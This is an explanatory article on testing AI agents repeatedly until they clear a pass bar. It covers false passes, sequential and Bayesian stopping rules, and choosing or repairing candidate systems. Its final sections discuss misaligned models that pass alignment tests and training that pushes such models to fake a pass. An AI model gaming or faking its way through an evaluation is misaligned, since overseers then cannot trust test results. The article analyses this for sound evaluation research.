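# Testing AI Systems Until They Pass in Simulated Environments

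## Test loops, simulated environments and the claims made from them

Developers usually test an AI system several times before they release it. They run it on a set of tasks and compare the result with a *pass bar*, the score or condition at which they accept the system. If the result falls short, they test again, with or without changing something first. *Retesting until a pass* means repeating this until a result clears the bar. A *stopping rule* determines when testing ends. It may be written in a plan, or it may just be a habit of stopping once a result looks good enough.

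Much of this testing takes place in a *simulated environment*, software that stands in for the setting where the system will be used, such as a virtual road, a copy of a shop's order database, or a language model that plays the customer. *Deployment* is the use of the system for its real purpose, with real users or in real surroundings. The people who approve a release want to know how the system will perform in deployment, but they usually have to judge by its score in a simulation.

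### One agent from first test to release

Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to handle returns and exchanges by chat. An agent here is a language model that can complete a task by calling a series of software tools. The parts of the shop's test come from a real benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a retailer with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It gives the agent fifteen tools and a written policy to follow, and tests it on 115 tasks.

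*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, defines a *task* as a single test case with fixed inputs and a criterion of success, and a *trial* as one attempt at it. In one of the retail tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. A second language model receives this description and writes her messages, and the agent sees only the messages. When the conversation ends, a program compares the order database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's replies for the two amounts. The trial scores one if everything matches and zero otherwise.

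The check is fast and objective but a little coarse. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still score 1.

The shop's developers pick twenty tasks and set the pass bar at eighteen successes. The agent succeeds at seventeen on the first run. In the transcripts, the developers find a conversation in which the customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allows one exchange per order, and the agent exchanged the first item immediately, so it could not exchange the second. (Yao and colleagues describe this failure in an agent running on GPT-4o.) The developers add an instruction telling the agent to collect every item to be exchanged before it calls the exchange tool. They run the twenty tasks again, count eighteen successes, and release the agent.

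Companies sell this routine as a product. Sierra's *Simulations*, a vendor's account of its own platform, describes suites of simulated conversations that clients can re-run at every update and use to block a release until chosen tests pass. Real customers then make requests that nobody scripted. Sierra's *Shipping and scaling AI agents* gives the example of a customer whose dog has chewed up a pair of shoes. The agent's mistakes in such conversations become new tests for the next round.

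### Four ways to test again

With seventeen successes against a bar of eighteen, the developers had choices other than the one they made.

They could *rerun* the test without changing the system, by putting the same agent through the same twenty tasks and taking the new score. The new data may well give a different score, because the model playing the customer phrases its requests differently each time.

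The developers could *extend* the run, keeping the 17 successes and adding trials. Ten more successes would bring the total to 27 out of 30, or 90%, and they could stop there. Here too only the data change, but the earlier failures stay in the count, whereas a rerun lets the developers leave them out.

They could *replace* the agent with another candidate, perhaps one that runs on a different language model. This changes the system and brings new data, but the tasks stay the same. Anthropic argues for keeping a suite of tasks ready because a team that has one can assess a new model and upgrade in days, while a team without one faces weeks of testing.

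The developers *repaired* the agent, meaning they changed it because of a particular failure. A repair also changes both the system and the data, but it links them in a way that a replacement built independently of the test does not. The developers wrote the new instruction after reading the results, then scored the agent on the same task that had prompted it.

Some failures have to be fixed. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from the country's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to identify outcomes that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and to have any such failure fixed and re-tested until it is resolved. This cycle of testing and repair is much older than language models. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on the US Department of the Air Force,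 an aircraft system that fails its developmental tests goes back to the engineers, and one that later fails under realistic operating conditions returns to developmental testing.

Developers sometimes change the test too. Yao and colleagues examined forty failed trials by hand and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then corrected. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, and 95% after the company fixed faulty grading and unclear tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software framework. Such corrections can be proper, but a team that looks for faults in the test only when the score is disappointing will fix the errors that lower the score and leave the ones that raise it.

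### Why testers simulate, and with what

Simulation is cheap and fast. In 2024 Yao and colleagues paid 38 cents per retail task for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer, and Sierra says its clients run more than 35,000 tests a day. Testers can also create rare events on demand, such as an awkward customer who might otherwise take months to turn up. Mistakes in a simulation do no harm, whether a virtual car hits a virtual pedestrian or an agent issues a wrong refund in a copied database.

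Simulated environments differ in what they imitate. Physics simulators compute motion, contact and light. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) discusses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a game engine, and MuJoCo, a physics engine that researchers have used to train robot hands.

A new version of a system can be tested by replaying logs of real use to it. Martinez (2025), on Salesforce's developer blog, describes turning past customer conversations into automated tests. The words in a log are real but fixed, so if the new agent asks a question that the old one never asked, the log has no answer to it.

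A sandbox with imitation tools gives an agent working copies of the software it will use, disconnected from the live versions. Singapore AISI says the copies should reproduce the real tools' outputs faithfully and be isolated well enough that a test cannot affect a live service. In some sandboxes, a language model generates the tools' responses.

A language model playing a user can reply to whatever the agent writes, which a log cannot do. Sierra varies the simulated customers' language, tone and ease with technology. But the models imitate users imperfectly. Yao and colleagues list limited reasoning and memory among their simulated customer's faults, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones.

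The shop's test combines imitation tools with a simulated customer, so it can depart from the real shop in either respect.

### Three claims

With eighteen successes out of twenty, the shop might say any of the following about its agent:

1. It passed this run.
2. Its success rate in this environment is at least *x*.
3. Its success rate in deployment is at least *x*.

The first claim reports something that happened, and anyone with the logs can check it. The second covers all the conversations that haven't been run but would follow if the simulation kept generating customers. The third is about human customers. "The agent handles returns" can mean any of the three, which makes it easy to move from the first claim to the third without noticing.

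*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that every step in such a chain needs its own evidence, and that good evidence for two steps is not enough unless the conclusion of the first is the premise of the second. It cites legal research tools that sellers advertised as free of hallucinations, or invented content, because of how the tools were designed. A later evaluation, with a plan fixed in advance, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

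The second claim may not follow from the first, because a mediocre agent sometimes does well by chance. How much luck matters depends on what "this environment" means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain, because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen.

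The *reality gap* separates the second claim from the third. It is a difference between simulated and real surroundings that changes how the system behaves or scores. Liu and David trace it to simulators' idealised assumptions, which leave out friction, changing light or sensor delay. The shop's simulator may leave out customers who misread an order number. Running more trials would not close the gap, because even a million simulated conversations would only give a very precise estimate of how well the agent serves simulated customers.

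Fitting to the test can invalidate either step. If the developers tuned the agent's instructions on their twenty tasks, the agent may do worse on a new task from the same simulator, which would make the second claim false. If they tuned the instructions to the habits of the model that plays the customer, the agent may handle every new simulated task and still do poorly with real people. The usual safeguard against the first problem is a *held-out test*, one that played no part in building, choosing or repairing the system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, ranks tuning and reporting on the same data among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. A held-out test in the same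 simulator does not help with the second problem, because the simulated customer has the same habits.

### Chance in numbers

The *true rate* is the share of tasks the agent would complete over an endless supply of tasks from the environment. Testers cannot observe it, so they estimate it from the *sample rate*, the share of tasks the agent completed in the trials they ran.

Take an agent whose true rate is 80%, and suppose the testers draw twenty tasks at random and run each once, with the bar at eighteen. The chance that this agent passes is

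$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=18}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{20-k} \approx 0.21.$$

An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts, tested on twenty independent tasks, passes exactly eighteen about 14% of the time, nineteen about 6% and twenty about 1%. It therefore clears a 90% bar about one time in five on a single run of the test. Statisticians call this a *false positive*. In testing it is a *false pass*, a result that clears the bar by chance although the agent's true rate in the test environment is below it. Each rerun increases the chance of getting at least one false pass.

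The 21% is the chance that an agent with a true success rate of 80% passes the test. It is not the chance that a passing agent is weak, which depends on how many weak agents take the test. If every candidate has a true rate of 80%, for example, every agent that passes is weak.

A *confidence interval* shows how far the true rate might plausibly lie from the sample rate. The procedure behind a 95% interval captures the true rate in about 95% or more of repetitions. For eighteen successes in twenty trials, a standard method gives an interval from about 68% to 99%, so the *x* in the second claim is nearer 68% than 90%. For 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to roughly 85% to 94%, and an agent with a true rate of 80% would score that high in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

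These figures assume that the testers fixed the number of trials beforehand and counted every run. The shop did not fully meet either condition. Its eighteen passes came from a second run, on tasks the developers had already studied, so the interval of 68% to 99% does not strictly apply to its agent.

### When stopping at a good result is reasonable

Stopping at the first good result is fine when one success is enough. A programmer who asks a model for a bug fix, checks each attempt and keeps the first that works loses only some time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. But Anthropic calculates that the same agent has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The second figure is more relevant to a shop, because each customer needs the agent to get it right the first time.

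Stopping can be reasonable for the shop as well. Its developers found a fault, fixed it and saw the fix work, and at some point another week of simulated conversations teaches them less than a cautious release with staff watching. Singapore AISI regards monitoring after release as essential in any case. Whether they should have stopped is separate from what they may claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) frames the question for deployed systems as which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions. Here the results would support the claim that the agent completed seventeen of twenty tasks with simulated customers, then eighteen of the same twenty after one change to its instructions. "The agent passed" is also true, but a reader could not tell from it that there was an earlier run or that the customers were software.

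## Repeating a test until the score is high enough

The shop's agent reached eighteen successes on its second run, after the developers had changed its instructions. It could also have passed by chance if they had changed nothing and run the twenty tasks again. An agent with a true success rate of 80% gets at least eighteen successes on about 21% of runs, so it has a 37% chance of passing at least once in two runs and a 50% chance in three.

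### Rerunning an unchanged agent

Let $a$ be the chance that an agent with too low a true rate passes a single run. It misses the bar with probability $1-a$. If the runs are independent, it misses on all $k$ of them with probability $(1-a)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one false pass}) = 1-(1-a)^k.$$

A larger test makes $a$ smaller, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The table uses a test of fifty tasks with a bar of 45, which is still 90%. It gives the chance of at least one pass for an agent with a true rate of 80% and for one with a true rate of exactly 90%.

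| Runs | 80% agent | 90% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 62% |
| 3 | 14% | 94% |
| 10 | 39% | over 99% |
| 20 | 63% | over 99% |

Developers can have an honest reason to rerun a test. An agent that deserves to pass still fails a single run 38% of the time, and a second run looks only fair. But the extra runs help the weaker agent too. On one planned run, a pass is about thirteen times as likely from the 90% agent as from the 80% agent. If the developers allowed themselves ten runs and report only that one of them passed, the ratio falls to about 2.6. (Choosing the best of several systems by score has a similar effect, because each candidate gets its own chance of a lucky run.)

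Developers who keep repeating the test will eventually pass. The 80% agent needs about 21 runs on average. At the 2024 prices Yao and colleagues paid, 61 cents per trial for the agent and the simulated customer together, all the trials in those runs would cost a little over $600.

Rerunning only the failed tasks raises the chance of passing even more. If the agent has an 80% chance of passing each task and gets one retry after each failure, its effective pass rate is 96%, and it passes at least 45 of 50 tasks about 99% of the time.

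Developers can rerun a test safely if they set the number of runs beforehand and count them all. With ten runs of fifty tasks, requiring at least 430 successes in the 500 trials would pass the 90% agent more than 99% of the time and the 80% agent less than once in a thousand. If developers count only the best run, they need a higher passing score. At 48 out of 50, the 80% agent has a 1.3% chance of passing at least one of ten runs.

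### When the runs share their tasks

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but reruns usually use the same tasks. Yao and colleagues note that in τ-bench, only the random output of the two language models varies between trials of the same task.

In an extreme case, an agent always completes four out of five kinds of task and always fails the fifth. Its score then depends entirely on which fifty tasks the developers drew. About 4.8% of draws contain at least 45 tasks that it can do, and the agent passes every run on those draws and none on the others. Ten runs on the same tasks therefore give it the same 4.8% chance of passing as one run, and ten passes in a row are no stronger evidence than one, since the last nine add no information.

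Most agents probably fall in between. Suppose an agent always completes thirty of the fifty tasks and completes each of the other twenty half the time. Its average score is still 80%, but its scores vary less from run to run. It passes a single run about 2% of the time and at least one run in ten about 19% of the time. Other kinds of dependence could raise the risk, but never above $k$ times $a$, which is 48% for ten runs at 4.8% each.

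Earlier runs can also affect later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the standard estimates from repeated trials require that no attempt change the outside state for later attempts. In the shop, if an agent returned Mei Davis's water bottle on the first run, the return would already be in the database on the second run unless the developers had restored the database.

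### Extending the same run

Extending a run keeps the earlier failures in the count, so it makes a false pass less likely than starting a new run does. The shop's agent had succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and needed ten straight successes to reach 27 out of 30. An agent with an 80% success rate has about an 11% chance of doing that. Its total chance of passing at either 20 or 30 trials is 23%, compared with 37% for two separate runs of 20.

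But 23% is still nearly double the agent's 12% chance of passing a single test of 30 trials. The gap is wider with more trials. If the developers check at 20, 30, 40 and 50 trials and stop as soon as the score is at least 90%, the 80% agent passes about 24% of the time. If they check only at 50, it passes 4.8% of the time. With repeated checks, most of the passes happen at 20 trials, because scores from small samples vary more around the true rate.

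A significance test removes that particular problem by adjusting the bar to the size of the sample. The testers calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the agent were no better than a baseline, and declare success when it is below 5%. Each look at the data then has a 5% chance of a false success on its own. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how errors accumulate when testers repeat such a test on a growing sample. The chance of at least one false success is about 14% with five looks and about 19% with ten. If each look used entirely new data, the chances would be 23% and 40%. They are lower with a growing sample because each look shares most of its data with the one before.

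Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who watches the p-value continuously is certain to get a false rejection if they keep testing. As data accumulate, the threshold for significance moves closer to the baseline, and random variation in the sample rate always crosses it eventually.

A fixed bar of 90% behaves differently, because it stays the same while the sample rate settles towards 80%. If the shop's developers started from seventeen out of twenty and kept adding trials indefinitely, checking the score after each one, an 80% agent would reach 90% only about 16% of the time. If they kept rerunning the test from scratch instead, it would be certain to pass eventually. So when the bar is a fixed score, discarding old failures is much more dangerous than keeping them and adding trials.

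### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two similar-looking measures answer opposite questions about repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For independent attempts with success rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If a system succeeds on 80% of attempts, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. The pass@k formula is the false-pass formula with the success rate in place of $a$.

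Pass^k is the right measure for the shop. Pass@k suits the programmer who keeps the first working bug fix, and also some safety tests, where a single success at something dangerous matters.

Testers can estimate both from $n$ recorded trials with $c$ successes. They ask what share of the possible selections of $k$ trials contains at least one success, or contains only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

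Researchers then average the estimates over tasks. These estimates are right on average but can be very rough. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row are all well served. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. With ten trials, the estimate can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so a ninth success would raise it from 2.2% to 20%.

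In 2024 an agent running on GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. If the agent had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was higher because 61% was an average over tasks, and the agent was reliable on some and poor on others.

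Newer models still show the gap between succeeding on every attempt and succeeding on at least one. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, gave each agent three attempts per task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts at 15 tasks and on at least one attempt at 26. On another group of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt, so retrying did not help.

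### A test that allows a look after every trial

Statisticians have known since the 1940s how to let testers check results during testing. Abraham Wald, who worked on quality control, devised a *sequential test*, in which the results determine how long testing lasts. Testers choose two success rates, one they must not accept and a higher one they want to accept, such as 80% and 90%. As results come in, they update the ratio of the results' probability under the higher rate to their probability under the lower rate.

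An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ times as likely to pass a trial as one that succeeds 80% of the time, and $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ times as likely to fail it. The testers therefore start with a likelihood ratio of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and halve it after each failure. To limit both kinds of error to about 5%, they pass the agent when the ratio reaches 19, reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise run another trial.

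One failure cancels almost six successes. An agent can pass after 25 successes without a failure, but that is very little evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand conversations. The shop's 17 out of 20 gives a ratio of 0.93, and its 18 out of 20 gives 2.1. By this measure, both runs were far too short to distinguish an agent that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

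By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 60 trials on average for the 80% agent and about 72 for the 90% agent. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 130. In exchange for this flexibility, the testers need more successes to pass at any particular point. At fifty trials, they need 47 successes to stop with a pass, while a test whose results were checked only once, at fifty trials, would need 45.

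The guarantee covers only agents whose true rate is at or below the lower rate. An agent with a true rate of 85% is almost exactly halfway between the lower and upper rates and passes a little over 40% of the time. Testers who consider such a pass false have to set the lower rate at 85%, which makes the test longer.

### Looks planned in advance

Results often arrive in batches, in which case a few scheduled looks at the data may be enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from clinical trials that Stuart Pocock published in 1977. Testers fix the number of looks and the batch size in advance. At each look, they calculate a test statistic from all the data so far and compare it with the same threshold, which is strict enough to hold the total chance of a false success across all looks at 5%. With five looks, each uses a significance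 level of about 1.6%.

Arviv and colleagues combine this with several stopping rules. The one closest to a pass bar is threshold crossing, in which testing ends once the entire margin of error around the model's score is above or below the threshold.

They tried the framework on existing results for 206 models that read both text and images. Users who accepted a margin of 2.5 points either way could skip 80% of the examples. In another experiment, they discarded any model that scored below 60 points and stopped testing the others once the margin reached two points, which used 30% of the full sample.

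They also compared a thousand pairs of models. With 95% confidence, a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs, and the adaptive method separated 76%. Some of that gain came from using more data, because the adaptive method could go on to the full benchmark when a pair was close. Even then, about 24% of the pairs could not be separated. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, also warns that separating close models may take almost the whole benchmark.

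Arviv and colleagues add that users can in principle stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantee. This holds for stopping early at a planned look, but the method assumes independent observations and a number of looks fixed in advance. Developers who fall short of the passing score at the last look and then run another batch therefore lose the guarantee.

### Betting against a weak agent

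*Anytime-valid* methods remove the need for a schedule. Their error guarantee holds however often testers check the results and whenever they stop. Zhou and colleagues explain these methods through betting. A tester starts with one unit of money and bets, trial by trial, against the hypothesis that the agent is too weak. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence against it.

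Wald's running ratio works as such a bet. The tester's money grows by a factor of 1.125 after a success and halves after a failure. With an 80% agent the average factor is

$$0.8\times1.125 + 0.2\times0.5 = 1,$$

so the bet is fair. With a weaker agent it loses money on average, and with a 90% agent it gains about 6% per trial. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that a fair or losing bet *ever* multiplies the starting money by $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. For a 5% error rate, the tester passes the agent when the fortune reaches 20.

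The tester may now extend a run as often as she likes, as long as she carries her money over. If she reruns the test from scratch, she discards a losing purse and starts again with one unit. Each new purse has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units by luck, so the formula for repeated runs applies again.

Zhou and colleagues use these bets for a harder problem, in which an auditor picks test cases based on earlier results. The auditor wants to know whether the system performs badly on some sizeable group of cases. She can declare a failure as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but she has to wait before declaring a pass. She must set a budget of *m* observations for finding a weak group, and Zhou and colleagues prove that before the *m*th observation, no anytime-valid test can correctly declare a pass at a higher rate than it would falsely declare one.

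They tried this on a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

In a separate experiment with artificially weakened systems, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed the weakness, and the systems passed. The statistics were correct for those audits, but controlling the error rate does not make up for tests that don't reach the weakness.

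### The cost of unlimited looks in robot trials

Anytime-valid methods protect testers who might continue indefinitely, but most testers will stop at some point. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. Researchers often have only ten to sixty trials to compare two control programs, or *policies*, because someone has to reset the scene after every trial. If a fixed-length test ends without an answer, adding trials and testing again invalidates its error rate. In simulations, a common fixed-length test exceeded its 5% error limit when Snyder and colleagues applied it as results came in.

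In their own method, STEP, the evaluator chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials. STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over the steps. Before testing begins, a program works out which pairs of success counts are far enough apart to justify stopping at each step. It makes these stopping regions as large as possible while keeping the risk of error within the limit when the two policies are equally good. The evaluator then runs trials until the counts enter the stopping region for the current step or the trials reach the maximum.

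Snyder and colleagues applied STEP and two other sequential methods to completed robot trials to see when each would have stopped. In a towel-folding task, an early version of a policy succeeded in 28 of 50 trials and a later version in 46 of 50. All three methods detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials per policy, so more than half the trials were unnecessary. In a task where two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, none of the methods reached a decision.

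STEP's advantage was clearest in hard comparisons. Across a set of simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials, while an anytime-valid method needed 554 and an older sequential method needed 578. The 32% saving that Snyder and colleagues report is relative to the older method. On the towel task, where the gap between the systems was large, the methods hardly differed. An evaluator with a firm upper limit on trials can therefore run fewer of them by giving up the option to continue indefinitely, mostly when the systems perform similarly.

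### The Bayesian reply

All these methods treat the reason for stopping as part of the evidence. Many Bayesian statisticians reject that premise. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the agent's possible true rates, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. For $s$ successes and $f$ failures,

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\,\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}.$$

The plan for stopping does not affect the posterior. Suppose one tester decides to run exactly twenty trials and sees eighteen successes, while another decides to stop at the eighteenth success and reaches it on the twentieth trial. The results could have come in 190 possible orders for the first tester and 171 for the second, so their probabilities differ by a constant factor. That factor does not depend on the success rate $\theta$, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and testers with the same prior reach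 the same posterior.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) calls this the Stopping Rule Principle and relies on it for *optstop*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that ends evaluations early. The principle is mathematically sound if the decision to stop depended only on the recorded results. When a team tests until it gets a pass, whether the principle supports trusting that pass depends on the prior and on what the team recorded.

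A wrong prior can make a tester too confident in an agent. Suppose she considers an agent equally likely to have a pass rate of 80% or 90%, and stops testing when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 in favor of 90%. Her posterior probability that the agent is the better one is then 95%. If her company produces only one 90% agent for every nine 80% agents, the correct probability is 68%. The error comes from her prior, not from how many times she checked the results.

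The dispute is sharper when the prior is smooth. Suppose the tester stops once she is 95% sure that the agent's rate is above 80%. For large samples, this is nearly the same calculation as a p-value, so an agent at exactly 80% will eventually pass if she keeps testing. A Bayesian can answer that her prior gave almost no weight to rates so close to 80%, and that her 95% is right on average over all the agents the prior describes. That won't reassure a regulator who wants a limit on the error for every weak agent, including those close to 80%.

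The more practical problem is incomplete reporting. Suppose developers run fifty tasks ten times, get 404 successes out of 500, and report only the best run, with 45 out of 50. That run alone favours a 90% agent over an 80% agent by about six to one, but the full record favours the 80% agent by more than a hundred million to one. A Bayesian who knew about the missing runs would not apply the formula above to the best run, because the developers chose it for its score. The Stopping Rule Principle can therefore justify extending a run, where every result stays in the count, but not rerunning the test and reporting only the pass.

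### Stopping at a set precision

Even on the Bayesian view, using optstop differs from stopping at a pass, because optstop ends testing when the estimate is precise enough, whichever side of the bar it falls on. After each batch of trials, it calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with a stated posterior probability (97% by default). In the main experiments, it stopped when the interval was narrower than five percentage points. A fallback rule ends testing when the interval has stopped shrinking.

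Rare successes need more care because a string of failures can make a near-zero estimate look precise. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking it. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which describes the tool, explains that finding one rare success can be the entire purpose of an evaluation.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score at three levels of performance, with about 2,000 planned trials in each. The evaluations ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened and full scores differed by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. Even the largest difference is small, though it could matter for an agent close to the passing score. Pilditch cautions that designs with fewer tasks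 or repetitions will save less.

The tool's intervals deserve more caution than its scores. In a simulation with known true rates, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The simulation used fixed sample sizes, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall. Pilditch attributes it to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the population rate. It may also arise partly because the interval describes the average over the tasks tested, while the simulation checked it against the wider population of tasks. The choice of tasks and the randomness of individual trials contributed equal variance in that simulation, so an interval that counted only one of them would contain the true rate about 82% of the time.

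The principle does not strictly apply to every part of optstop either. For individual tasks, the tool adjusts its prior to the observed results, and Pilditch acknowledges that the principle does not cover such a prior. He argues that the adjustment has less effect as data accumulate and that the most important decisions, which concern whole groups of tasks, use fixed priors.

Stopping at a set precision introduces a small bias. Intervals for a success rate narrow faster near 100% than near 50%, so a test tends to end a little sooner when the agent has been lucky. But the test can still end with a score of 82% against a bar of 90%, which a team that stops only at a pass would never report. The rule protects against repeating a test until it passes only if the precision target stays fixed. If developers see 82%, decide that they need a narrower interval and keep sampling until the score improves,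 they are extending the run until it passes. AISI says that optstop records each stopping decision and the reason for it, so a reader with the full log could see where the target changed.

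## Selecting a system by a test and changing it to pass

When developers rerun or extend a test, the agent stays the same, so a better score can only come from luck. Replacing or repairing the agent can produce a better one. But a new or altered agent can also pass this particular test without being better, and developers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

### Drawing new candidates until one passes

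A post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend, gives a numerical example of the replace loop. In the example, developers have a list of ideas for training a model. A model trained using a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being *aligned*, meaning that it really pursues the goals its developers intended. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

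They train a model and test it once. If it fails, they throw it away and train another on a new random idea. Out of every hundred candidates, ten are aligned and nine of those pass. Ninety are misaligned and nine of those pass too, so half of the passing models are aligned:

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1} = 0.5.$$

Since 18% of candidates pass, the developers train $1/0.18\approx5.6$ models on average before they get one.

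Throwing away failures does no harm here because each failure concerns a model that the developers have discarded. The failed runs of the shop's agent were evidence about the same agent that later passed, so throwing them away made a pass nearly worthless. The same problem would arise here if the developers gave every candidate up to ten tries at the test. If each try had an independent 10% chance of error, 65% of the misaligned models would pass at least once, and only about 15% of the passing models would be aligned.

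A second test of the same quality raises the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90% if the two tests' errors are independent. Out of a hundred candidates, about eight aligned models and one misaligned model pass both tests, so the developers need to try about eleven candidates on average to find one that passes. If both tests made mistakes on exactly the same models, the chance would stay at 50%.

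The method does much worse when good candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. The post acknowledges that selection achieves little in that case.

### Training a model against the test

Developers could also use the test during training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that improve some score. The post assumes that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is a misaligned model with almost the same weights that passes. If the developers add a penalty for failing, training will probably push a misaligned model towards the similar one that passes. Almost every model then passes, and about 10% of them are aligned, the same share as without the test.

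The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. The post acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave, and supports it with an analogy about two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. That person probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by has a chatbot translate it.

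*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same site, objects that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds, for any method of training:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\text{odds before the test}.$$

In the original example, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are even. If training on the test makes it useless, the ratio falls to 1, but training still gives better odds than selection if it raises the base rate above 50%. According to the reply, this could happen if developers apply the test early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass and its values can still change. A large training run might also cost billions of dollars, so a developer may not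 be able to afford the 5.6 runs that selection needs on average to produce a pass.

Neither post reports an experiment. The disagreement is about how much a model improves when it is trained on a test and how much that training spoils the test, and both can vary by test.

### Candidates with the same faults

The 50% also depends on each new candidate having a 10% chance of being aligned, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The reply describes this as very unrealistic, because the ideas come from one research community and may share the same mistakes. If so, each failure should lower the developers' estimate of the base rate.

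Suppose instead that there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas in the example work and an even chance that none of them do. The average base rate is still 10%, and if the first candidate passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But developers who keep drawing candidates will eventually get a pass in either case. If 20% of the ideas work, 69% of passing models are aligned, and if none work, no passing model is. The chance that the search ends with an aligned model is therefore about 35%. If the first nine candidates fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only 21%, because nine failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

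Developers also rarely draw candidates at random. As the original post acknowledges, they normally use earlier candidates' scores to choose the next one, and they try to get the highest score they can. Its author still thinks this is closer to drawing at random than to training on the test. The reply recommends going further by using failures to decide which ideas to drop. That can raise the base rate, but it also means the test influences which candidates are tried, so later ones are more likely to suit the test whether or not they are any better.

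### Repairing a candidate that failed

A repair falls between these extremes. Developers read the failures and choose a change that should prevent them, rather than picking one blindly, but they don't usually train the agent's weights directly to pass the test.

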